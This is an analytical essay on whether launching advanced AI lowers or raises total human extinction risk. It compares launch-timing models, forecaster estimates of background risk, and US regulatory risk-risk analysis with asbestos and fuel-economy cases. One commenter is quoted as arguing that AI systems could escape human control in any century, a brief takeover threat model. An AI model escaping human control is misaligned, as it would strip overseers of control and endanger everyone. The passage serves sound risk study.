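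### Never, now or later

The table compares three options over a century. AI risk starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year, and a successful AI removes all background risk. The last column gives the total risk if the AI is launched at the best time under Binder's model.

| Background hazard per year | Never launch | Launch now | Best wait | Total risk after best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 20% | 30 years | 3.9% |
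| 0.3% | 26% | 20% | 19 years | 8.4% |
| 1% | 63% | 20% | 8 years | 16% |
| 2.5% | 92% | 20% | None | 20% |

With a hazard of 0.3% or 1% a year, launching now is safer than never launching, so an advocate could truthfully claim that the AI removes more risk than it adds. But launching now is more dangerous than waiting, by 11.6 percentage points at the 0.3% hazard and 4 at the 1% hazard. On these assumptions, the two comparisons conflict for every hazard between about 0.22% and 2.5% a year.

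At 0.1%, a government that considered only "now" and "never" could make the opposite mistake. Launching now would roughly double the total risk, so the government would ban the technology permanently. Humanity would then face a 9.5% risk over the century, although waiting 30 years would have reduced it to 3.9%.

A longer horizon makes it easier for a launch to pass the test when the comparison is with never launching. If the background hazard stays constant and the horizon has no end, humanity is certain to die out without AI, so even a launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone lowers the total risk. The best waiting time does not change with the horizon in this way, because no risk remains after a successful launch.

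But the waiting time depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that no one has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. Suppose again that AI risk starts at 20% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. If safety work reduces AI risk by only 1% a year, the best wait is 79 years. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer that devotes all its computing power to safety research can halve the danger every 2.9 months, which would make the best wait a little over two years. If safety work reduces AI risk by less than about 0.4% a year, launching immediately is best in Binder's model, because the model has no time limit and the background hazard would eventually kill everyone anyway. Over a single century, though, never launching would be safer.

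The rate may also change over time. Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once researchers can study a finished system and use it to help them. In his more detailed models, which still count individual lives rather than extinction, the best course is therefore often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. "Now" and "later" can then apply to different stages of the same project.

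Waiting at that stage may carry more risk than the background hazard alone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the risk from AI into a step risk, from building a stronger system, and a state risk, from running the existing one. A pause stops only the step risk. Bostrom adds that systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or bring major powers closer to war. In the timing formula, either danger would make each year of waiting more dangerous and so shorten the best delay.

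Even a short delay could make a large difference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* bases its main scenario on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The developer can instead put all its computing power into safety research at first, then whatever it can spare, and follow the original development path no more than a year late. This reduces the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to keep the monthly danger below its limit. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not measurements, but they show that a choice between only "now" and "never" can leave out an option with much lower risk.

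A developer could also spend more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts with a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and assumes that spending could eliminate half of it. Using the values that American agencies place on a human life, he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income a year. In most of the cases he considers, it is at least 1%, even if he gives no weight to future generations. A project could therefore be safer than having no AI and still be much more dangerous than the same project with a larger safety budget.

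None of these models includes the politics of a delay. Bostrom warns that a pause might move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or might become permanent. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

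## How much extinction risk there is for AI to remove

AI cannot remove more extinction risk than other causes pose. If background risk over a century is 1%, an AI with a 2% chance of killing everyone raises the total, even if it would otherwise end war, disease and asteroid impacts. When the alternative is a world in which nobody launches advanced AI, background risk is therefore a ceiling on break-even risk, however capable the AI is. Anyone who defends a project by its net effect on extinction has to show that humanity faces enough risk without it to offset the risk it adds.

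### Natural dangers

Nobody can measure the human extinction rate directly, because humans have never gone extinct, and adding up the known hazards might leave some out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead used how long humans have survived to put an upper bound on the rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a hazard rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so this bound is tighter but less certain. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the two-million-year history of the genus *Homo* gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

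Over a century, these bounds come to 0.7%, 0.11% and 0.011%. An AI that removed every natural danger but no others would raise total extinction risk if its own risk exceeded 0.7%, and the threshold is probably closer to 0.01%.

One objection is that only a species that survives long enough to study fossils can do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that humans needed some chance development, such as language, before they could do science. If extinction rates were high, only lineages that developed science early would survive to do it, and their record would be short. With an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and a development that takes a million years on average, the typical surviving scientist would find a record of about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence of a low rate. In this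 model, the correction raises the 1-in-14,000 bound by a factor of about 1.2 at most, and the less certain bounds by a factor of less than 2. The bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk since prehistory. It does not cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, and natural diseases are a borderline case because air travel now spreads them. An argument that AI would protect humanity therefore has to rest mainly on human-made dangers, for which there is no record going back to prehistory.

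### Estimates that include human-made dangers

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the fossil study, estimated these dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. Hadshar's article with the Forecasting Research Institute lists his estimates of 3.3% for engineered pathogens and 0.1% for nuclear war. Ord also gave 0.1% each to climate change and other environmental damage. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites his estimate of 0.01% for all natural dangers together.

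If AI risk is independent of the other risks, Ord's figures imply a non-AI risk of about 7.4%, because dividing the 5/6 chance of surviving everything by the 9/10 chance of surviving AI gives a 92.6% chance of surviving the rest. The causes listed here make up about half of the 7.4%, and the remainder comes from other human-made dangers, including future technologies. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, so 7.4% probably overstates the extinction risk that Ord had in mind.

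The Forecasting Research Institute gathered estimates of extinction risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Since nobody could check the long-range forecasts in time to award prizes, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

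The two groups remained far apart. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The table shows the medians by cause. Its expert figures come from specialists in each subject. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means a population below 5,000.

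| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The widest gap is over extinction by engineered pathogens, where the experts' median is a hundred times higher. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and that the organisers had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* attributes much of the disagreement over nuclear extinction to uncertainty about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

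Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report a more recent estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In March 2026, its users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner also cite a warning that such forecasts may be too optimistic, because forecasters who underestimate the risk won't lose points if everyone dies.

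### What these figures permit

The next table puts each estimate into the break-even formula. Nobody knows how much of the other risk AI would remove, so the table shows both full removal and the 60% used in earlier examples.

| Source of estimate | AI risk | Non-AI risk, and break-even if AI removes all of it | Break-even if AI removes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers only, 1-in-870,000 bound | – | 0.011% | 0.007% |
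| Natural dangers only, 1-in-14,000 bound | – | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.62% | 0.37% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 7.4% | 4.6% |

The tournament's non-AI figures are rough because they come from subtracting AI risk from the total, and medians from different questions need not add up. Adding the separate medians for pathogens, nuclear weapons and natural disasters gives only 0.09% for superforecasters and about 1.6% for experts. The most extinction risk AI could remove this century is between 0.09% and 7.4%, depending on whose estimates one uses and how one combines them.

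People who think AI is very dangerous tend to think other things are dangerous too, so a higher ceiling usually comes with a higher estimate of AI risk. AI risk is above the ceiling on Ord's and Metaculus's figures, but below it on the tournament's. To keep total risk from rising, AI would have to remove at least about 61% of the other risk by the superforecasters' estimates, and about 97% by the experts'.

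Both results depend on forecasts of AI-caused extinction that are lower because nobody might build advanced AI this century. A developer deciding whether to launch needs to know the risk if it launches. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy to a similar degree, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The new medians are above the respective ceilings of 0.62% and 3.1%. The follow-up question mentioned only "human extinction", so some participants may have included causes other than AI. In that case, 1% and 6% are estimates of total risk with AI, and they are still higher than the risk without it.

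The forecasters' record is little help in choosing between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions whose answers were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' short-range accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk.

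Being able to wait lowers the acceptable AI risk further, as it does in Binder's model. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each year of research on making AI safe would reduce AI risk by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, each year of waiting adds 0.0001 points of risk from natural dangers, and about 0.08 points from all non-AI dangers together. If that guess is right, delay reduces total risk unless some other new technology is about to become far more dangerous.

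### Dangers that AI may increase

The formula treats background risk as separate from AI, but AI could increase that risk by helping someone design a pathogen or by making a war more likely. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI-related weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even with practical safeguards.

Small increases of this kind can cancel most of the benefit. If the tournament's experts are right, pathogens and nuclear weapons together pose a 1.56% risk of extinction. An AI that removed all of that risk would have a break-even risk of 1.56%. If it instead ended the nuclear risk but raised the risk from engineered pathogens from 1% to 1.5%, its break-even risk would fall to about 0.05%.

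Forecasts of background risk may also include dangers that AI creates. Williams suggests that the biorisk experts might have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their 1% is AI risk, and counting it as background would credit AI with removing a danger that would not exist without it. The forecasts could also understate background risk, because tournament participants were forecasting the world they expected, which for many of them included advanced AI. Anyone who expected AI to prevent pandemics would have given a lower figure than for a world without it.

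In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts disagree about whether AI risk can be separated from other catastrophic risks. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel for the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert expects a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others thought war and disease were substantial dangers even without AI.

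These answers also hint at how much other risk the panel expected AI to remove. Other causes account for roughly 5 points with rapid AI progress. They also account for roughly 5 points with slow progress, where AI's share is 2 points and the median expert attributes about 30% of the total to AI. The figures don't suggest that the panel expected faster AI progress to greatly reduce the risk from other causes, though combining medians is imprecise and the institute left questions about AI's benefits to its next survey.

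### Catastrophes with survivors

Killing nearly everyone is much harder than killing a large share of humanity. As *Extinction of the human species* explains, a catastrophe would have to reach people in very different environments across the Earth and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 commentary on the forecasts, argues that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated groups. It suggests that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because an AI could hunt down survivors.

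Superforecasters in the tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was 54 times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. For AI the ratio was less than 6. By their estimates, an AI that prevented every nuclear catastrophe would remove 4 percentage points of catastrophic risk but only 0.074 points of extinction risk. It would pass the extinction test only if its own extinction risk were no more than 0.074%.

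Counting expected deaths would permit a higher extinction risk. A 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity means an expected loss of at least 0.4% of the people alive. Preventing it would therefore justify an extinction risk of 0.4%, more than five times the limit when only extinction counts. The stricter limit reflects a judgement that extinction is worse than the number of deaths alone implies, because it also ends the human future. A developer who points to the wars and pandemics that AI might prevent is mostly describing a reduction in deaths, which counts for little in a test confined to extinction.

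### Whether the danger will pass

All the ceilings so far cover about a century. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 9.5% over a century and 63% over a millennium. At that rate, by the formula that Growiec and Prettner use, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. If the tournament's non-AI risks continued at this century's yearly rate for a thousand years, they would reach about 8% on the superforecasters' figures and 33% on the experts'. Ord's non-AI risks would reach 54%.

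But the hazard may not stay constant. If it were 0.1% a year for one century and then fell to zero without help from AI, the ceiling would stay at 9.5% over any longer period. So the case for accepting a large AI risk on long-term grounds holds only if the danger would persist without AI and would end, or at least shrink greatly, with it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for passing through a dangerous period faster. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology, so faster progress reduces total exposure by shortening the time spent at each level. If a dangerous stage has a hazard of 0.1% a year and lasts 200 years, the risk of extinction during it is 18%. Moving through it twice as fast reduces the risk to 9.5%. Stopping is the worst choice because the hazard then continues forever. They ask readers to imagine the world repeatedly returning to its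 condition in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but if the nuclear standoffs that followed were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

This helps only if later technology is safer. Otherwise extinction is certain at any speed. Their second model gives a reason to expect more safety: as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption to reduce danger. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, the hazard is proportional to

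A^α × x^β

where β is greater than both α and 1, and α is positive. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. When technology improves fourfold, a society that halves *x* keeps the hazard where it was and still doubles its consumption. If it reduces *x* to 0.4 of its earlier value, the hazard falls by 36% and consumption still rises by 60%. With sensible policy, risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

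Their argument does not transfer easily to a decision about AI. It assumes that all technologies speed up together, but an AI project might speed up dangerous ones before the defences against them are ready. In one of their examples, defences improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. The first two models also describe state risks, which build up with time. For a step risk such as the launch of a superintelligence, going faster need not reduce the danger, and never taking the step might avoid it.

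Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity faces a short period of high risk followed by a long period of very low risk. One argument for the hypothesis is that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no precise version of this argument in which risk would fall below 1% a century. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would protect them from some disasters but probably not from bioterrorism or a hostile AI.

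Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument, but he criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model for tying danger to consumption when the worst dangers seem to come from technology itself. He also questioned whether spending more on safety would work and whether real governments would follow the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their 2024 model, in which technology directly raises the hazard, withstands his criticism. This change addresses his first point but not the other two, because the model still assumes that giving up consumption reduces the hazard and that a planner chooses the best policy.

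Thorstad left aside the possibility that AI would end the danger, saying it raised too many questions for one paper. Larks, commenting on Harris's summary, objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, thought it wishful to expect AI to reduce every risk to almost nothing permanently. In titotal's example, humanity faces a 20% extinction risk each century and an AI permanently halves it, which raises the expected future from four centuries to nine. Such an AI would break even over a single century if building it carried an 11% risk of extinction. The break-even risk rises to 69% over ten centuries, although humanity would then have an 89% chance of dying out in that time with or without the AI.

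Wei Dai, also commenting, doubted that a 10% risk could recur every century, because a civilisation at the limits of technology would face no new surprises and could defend against every known danger, unless some threat had no practical defence. Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, argued that AI might be a recurring danger too, since AI systems could escape human control in any century while people remained less capable than the systems. The formula includes AI risk only once, at launch. A 1% risk that recurred every century would add up to nearly 10% over a millennium.

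## Risk-risk and health-health analysis in regulation

A measure that prevents some deaths can cause others, so regulators have long faced smaller versions of the question whether AI would remove more risk than it adds. In the United States, scholars and officials developed two methods of counting both the deaths prevented and the deaths caused. Risk-risk analysis compares the danger that a measure reduces with any new dangers it creates. Health-health analysis also counts the deaths that result from the measure's cost, since poorer people tend to die sooner. Both are versions of the net-change test, with the world without the measure as the baseline.

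### Target risks and countervailing risks

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave the fullest account of risk-risk analysis in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. They call the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and a danger that the measure creates or increases a countervailing risk. They distinguish four cases according to whether the countervailing risk involves the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it threatens the same people. The examples in the table come from Rascoff and Revesz's *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), a critique of the method by two legal scholars.

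| Name | Harm | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | After a ban on cyclamate sweeteners because of cancer risk, consumers switched to saccharin, which researchers also linked to cancer |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of some cancers but allows more infections |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Recycling lead batteries exposes smelter workers and people living nearby to lead |
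| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Fuel-economy rules reduce pollution but lead to smaller, less safe cars |

The net-change test treats all four alike. If battery recycling prevented ten cases of lead poisoning across a country and caused nine around a smelter, it would pass, even though the people near the smelter would be worse off. Hansson would object that they bear the risk without a fair share of the benefit.

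Rascoff and Revesz instead sort countervailing risks by how directly the measure causes them. Removing intact asbestos from a school causes harm directly, by releasing fibres that would otherwise have stayed in place. Other harms depend on how people react. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps made parents careless about where they kept medicines, which he called a lulling effect. Rascoff and Revesz reply that taking less care isn't always a loss. Drivers who go 65 miles an hour instead of 60 because they are wearing seat belts presumably value the time they save, although the overall result is unclear if they endanger other people.

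### Deaths caused by spending

In 1980 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew attention to the link between wealth and health in an article called *Richer Is Safer*. Safety rules cost money, which people pay through higher prices, lower wages or smaller profits. If they then spend less on food, housing and medical care, some of them may die earlier. Ralph Keeney turned this into a number in 1990 by estimating how much lost income leads to one extra death. For a rule that costs *C*,

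induced deaths = C / V

where *V* is the cost per induced death. If the rule directly saves *L* lives, its net effect on the number of lives saved is

L − C/V

so the rule costs lives on balance when *C*/*L*, the cost of each life saved, is higher than *V*.

Keeney's estimate of *V* was $7.25 million in 1980 dollars, which Rascoff and Revesz convert to $14.7 million in 1999 dollars. In 1999 Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Viscusi estimated it at $15 million.

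A 1989 asbestos rule shows how the formula works. In it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all uses of asbestos in stages. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Its ruling gives the EPA's estimates of what each part of the ban would cost and how many lives it would save over 13 years. The table applies a *V* of $15 million to those estimates, a calculation the court did not make.

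| Banned product | Lives saved directly | Cost | Induced deaths | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | 8.5–15.1 | 5.5–12.1 lives lost |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | 1.5–2.3 | 1.2–1.9 lives lost |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | 3.1–12.1 | Between 0.3 saved and 8.7 lost |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | 13.8–17.5 | 14.5–18.2 lives saved |

The asbestos costs are in older dollars than the $15 million, so a consistent calculation would give somewhat more induced deaths. The 13-year limit probably matters more. The EPA stopped counting in 2000, and the judges objected that a 20-year-old starting work would face workplace dangers for more than 30 years after that. If the pipe ban kept saving lives at the same rate and at no further cost, it would break even after 37 to 66 years.

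Cost-benefit analysis is usually stricter than health-health analysis. The EPA valued a life at $6 million in 1999 dollars, so a rule that cost $10 million for each life saved would fail its cost-benefit test but would still prevent more deaths than it caused if *V* were $15 million. Some laws, including the section of the Clean Air Act on air-quality standards, forbid agencies to weigh costs. Health-health analysis appealed to critics of regulation partly because an analyst who compares deaths with deaths can claim to be weighing only health.

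The estimates of *V* are open to serious doubt. Richer people may be healthier because money buys better care, but illness also stops people from earning. Rascoff and Revesz cite a study that tried to separate the two effects and reached no firm conclusion. They add that the money firms spend on compliance becomes income for others, such as workers who clean up toxic waste. The effect on health also depends on who pays. If Bill Gates paid $6 million to save a life, his own health would probably not suffer, so a government worried about induced deaths could change who pays instead of weakening the rule.

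Graham and Wiener left these deaths out of risk-risk analysis because any government spending could cause them, whether or not its purpose was safety. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wanted to include them. He proposed a law requiring agencies to ensure, as far as feasible, that their rules did not create countervailing risks greater than the risks they regulated. This would have made the net-change test binding on every agency. Several general bills requiring agencies to consider countervailing risks failed in the 1990s, but Congress added such a requirement to the drinking-water law in 1996.

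### What the courts decided

Judges took up both methods in the early 1990s, but none of the three rulings described here ordered an agency to choose the option with the fewest deaths.

*International Union, UAW v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 1991) concerned a rule that required employers in almost every industry to lock off a machine's power before anyone serviced it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) estimated that the rule could prevent 122 deaths a year. The statute said only that safety standards had to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate". OSHA read this as allowing it, once it had found a significant risk, to do nothing or to require precautions that would take an industry to the edge of ruin. The court held that this reading gave the agency too much power and sent the rule back for a better explanation, but left it in force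 in the meantime. The judges said that OSHA could lawfully read the statute as requiring benefits to outweigh costs, but that other readings might also be acceptable.

Health-health analysis appears only in a separate opinion by Judge Stephen Williams, which neither of the other judges joined. Williams cited Keeney's study and another that linked a 1% rise in income to a fall in mortality of about 0.05%. He acknowledged that health might also affect income, and concluded that nobody should assume that stricter regulation saves lives. He did not say that the lock rule would cause deaths. OSHA gave further reasons in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1993). The court found the agency's explanations adequate in 1994, according to OSHA's *General Motors Corporation*, a later case about the same rule.

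The White House budget office went further than the court had. In March 1992 James MacRae, the acting head of its regulatory review section, suspended the review of OSHA's proposed limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants. Citing Williams's opinion, MacRae asked OSHA to consider whether the cost of the limits would harm workers' health by reducing their incomes. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". The office backed down within days of a Senate hearing. Congressional auditors found that it had used health-health analysis to avoid a legal ban on cost-benefit analysis, and had made technical errors.

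A case about fuel economy standards gave a clearer example of a countervailing risk. The law required each major carmaker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had declined to relax the standard for 1990. Two advocacy groups argued that the standard pushed companies into building smaller cars, which protect people less well in a crash. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992), Williams wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the agency had evaded the argument and had to reconsider.

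NHTSA had pointed out that between 1982 and 1987 average fuel economy rose from 26.6 to 28.2 miles per gallon while the average new car became two pounds heavier. Williams answered that buyers had wanted bigger cars in those years, so the average car would have gained more weight without the standard. The agency had to compare a world with a stricter standard to a world with a looser one, rather than cars in 1982 to cars in 1987. For the same reason, it could not count airbags as compensation unless the standard had caused carmakers to install them.

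Williams did not settle how many people the standard killed. He mentioned an estimate, from a study Graham had co-written, of thousands of deaths a year for the cars of each model year, but thought that even a few dozen would require a serious analysis. The ruling left NHTSA free to accept those deaths. Williams wrote that the agency could have said the standard might kill 200 to 500 people a year and that the oil savings were worth it. Chief Judge Abner Mikva dissented on this part of the case because he thought the agency had already given a reasonable answer. NHTSA kept the standard, and the court rejected another challenge three years later, as ELR's *Competitive Enter. Inst. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1995) reports. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which lost that challenge, notes in *CEIs CAFE Litigation* (2011) that the judges still found the agency's treatment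 of safety troubling.

The asbestos case had the largest immediate effect, because the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban for everything except products that were no longer made. Nearly three-quarters of the cancer deaths that the EPA hoped to prevent came from brakes and similar parts. According to a study the agency had commissioned, other materials might not be safe in cars with brakes designed for asbestos, but the EPA did not estimate how many crashes could result. It also declined to assess the danger from PVC pipe, the most likely substitute for asbestos pipe, although it had estimated in separate proceedings that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year. The judges wrote that a death counts the same whichever product causes it.

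The court required the EPA to compare the dangers of a substitute with those of the banned product only when someone produced credible evidence that the substitute was harmful. It did not require the agency to test every possible substitute, and it did not find that the ban would kill more people than it saved.

The judges focused mainly on the law's requirement that the EPA use the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. The agency had compared no further regulation under that law with an end to asbestos manufacturing, but had not worked out the costs and benefits of anything in between, such as stricter workplace controls, which might have been better than either. Comparing only launching an AI now with never launching it leaves out intermediate options in the same way. The dispute over asbestos continued for decades, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Auto Alliance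 Amicus Brief* (2025) supported an industry challenge to a later EPA rule on chrysotile, or white asbestos.

### The neglected benefits

Rascoff and Revesz argue that risk-risk analysis, as people practise it, counts only the harmful side effects of regulation. They found that the leading scholars, judges and legislative proposals searched for countervailing risks and almost always ignored side benefits. If *T* is the fall in the target risk, *K* the countervailing risk and *A* the fall in other risks, a complete calculation would be

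net reduction in risk = T − K + A

and most analysts left out *A*.

The unplanned benefits of a regulation can be large. American limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also made exhaust fumes less deadly to breathe. Accidental deaths from exhaust fumes fell by half over roughly two decades, even though the number of cars grew. Rascoff and Revesz cite a study in which these unplanned benefits exceeded the planned ones. Another study estimated that a $25-per-ton tax on carbon emissions would also reduce ordinary pollutants, bringing health and other benefits worth $13 to $14 per ton.

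They trace the omission to the method's origins in the deregulation campaigns of the 1980s and 1990s. The review process then reinforced it, because the budget office and the courts gave more attention to a rule's opponents, who had an incentive to look for new dangers but not for extra benefits.

Graham and Wiener argued that side benefits should be rarer than countervailing risks. In their account, organised groups persuade officials to move a risk onto people who have no voice in the decision, and no similar process produces accidental benefits. Officials who foresaw such benefits would seek support from the people who stood to gain, or narrow the rule so as not to provide them without support in return. Rascoff and Revesz answer that this argument applies only to risk transfers and transformations, since in the other two cases the same people bear both risks. They also doubt that officials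 would spend time removing benefits, which would often be impossible. For example, a limit on sulphur dioxide that also reduces greenhouse gases does so whether or not the people who benefit supported it.

Other defenders addressed the charge of political bias. Viscusi said that limits on regulation were not necessarily bad, and that oversight was meant to ensure that rules served society's interests. Wiener described risk-risk analysis as a way to make regulation more effective, and one case supports him. In 1999, as Rascoff and Revesz report, a federal appeals court told the EPA to consider whether stricter limits on ground-level ozone would expose people to more ultraviolet light. The agency studied the question and proposed to keep its standard, because it judged the extra harm negligible compared with the benefits.

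Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Graham took charge of the budget office's regulatory review in 2001, and Revesz had represented environmental groups in the Supreme Court. Rascoff and Revesz gave examples that show leaving out side benefits is a mistake, but they did not count how often each kind of side effect occurs, so their article does not establish that the average regulation is better than risk-risk analysts had thought.

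### How far the analogy reaches

Both supporters and opponents of advanced AI could use risk-risk analysis. For a government that banned superintelligence, the target risk would be extinction caused by AI, and the countervailing risk would be the wars and pandemics that an AI might have prevented. A developer could instead present its AI as the protective measure, with extinction caused by AI as the countervailing risk. The subtraction gives the same answer either way, but the burden of explanation shifts. In the asbestos case, the agency proposing the measure bore that burden once others had produced credible evidence of a new danger.

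Graham and Wiener define a countervailing risk as one that results from an activity meant to reduce risk, so the developer's version fits only a project that exists for that purpose. A company that builds AI mainly to sell it is more like a carmaker than a safety agency, and any protection its AI gives against pandemics is a side benefit. Rascoff and Revesz's argument supports counting that benefit, if somebody examines it as carefully as the harm.

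Replacing one cause of extinction with another looks like an offset in Graham and Wiener's classification, since the harm is the same and it threatens everyone. But background risk builds up over a century, while the risk from a launch comes all at once. A launch therefore moves some of the danger from people not yet born to people alive now, who could make the same complaint as the people living near the smelter.

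The regulators also had much better data. They could count crashes and factory accidents, and even then opinions on the fuel standard ranged from no effect on safety to thousands of deaths a year. There are no such records for human extinction, and the forecasts in the previous section put the risk that AI could remove this century anywhere between 0.09% and 7.4%. Williams's point about airbags makes the estimate harder still, because a developer could not take credit for vaccines or arms treaties that people would have produced without its AI.

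Regulators can usually correct their mistakes, because the harms they deal with recur and leave survivors. Doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women until 1961, when reports of birth defects led to its worldwide withdrawal. In 1998 American regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy. If launching an AI caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to correct the mistake. A mistaken ban on AI would be easier to undo, unless, as Bostrom fears, it became permanent or another catastrophe came first.

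Health-health analysis is even less useful in a test of extinction risk. Suppose that delaying AI lowered world income by 1% for one year. At the rate Williams cited, about 31,000 more people would die, on top of the 62 million who die every year. An extinction risk of 1 in 260,000 would cause the same number of expected deaths among people now alive. These figures are only illustrative, because the study behind that rate may not show cause and effect. Even if the rate were exact, lost income does not by itself wipe out humanity, so those deaths would not count in a test confined to extinction. Jones used a different regulatory tool, the value that American agencies place on a life, to calculate how much society should spend on AI safety. That value measures what people would pay to avoid a risk of death, not whether total risk has gone up or down.

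In the court cases, different parties also made the decision, challenged it and reviewed it. Asbestos companies had an interest in showing that the substitutes were dangerous, but they had to convince the EPA or a panel of judges. A developer that decides for itself that its AI lowers total risk does all three jobs. It has good reason to look for wars and pandemics that its AI might prevent, and much less reason to look for pathogens that its AI might help someone design. Even NHTSA and the EPA, which had no product to sell, passed over inconvenient dangers until somebody took them to court.

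## Whether speculative risk reductions should count in full

A developer can create danger by building and launching an AI system, but the system protects people against other dangers only if a series of later steps succeeds. According to the asymmetry claim, an assessor should therefore count the added risk in full but discount or ignore the reduction in other risks.

### The chain of successes

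In the total-risk formula, the claim concerns *f*, the share of background risk that the AI would remove. Even if humanity survives the launch, four things have to go right before *f* rises above zero. The AI has to be aligned, meaning it does what people want, because a system that kills nobody may still be too unreliable to use. People have to use it for protection, not only for profit or military advantage. The protection has to work. Finally, governments and the public have to adopt it before the danger strikes.

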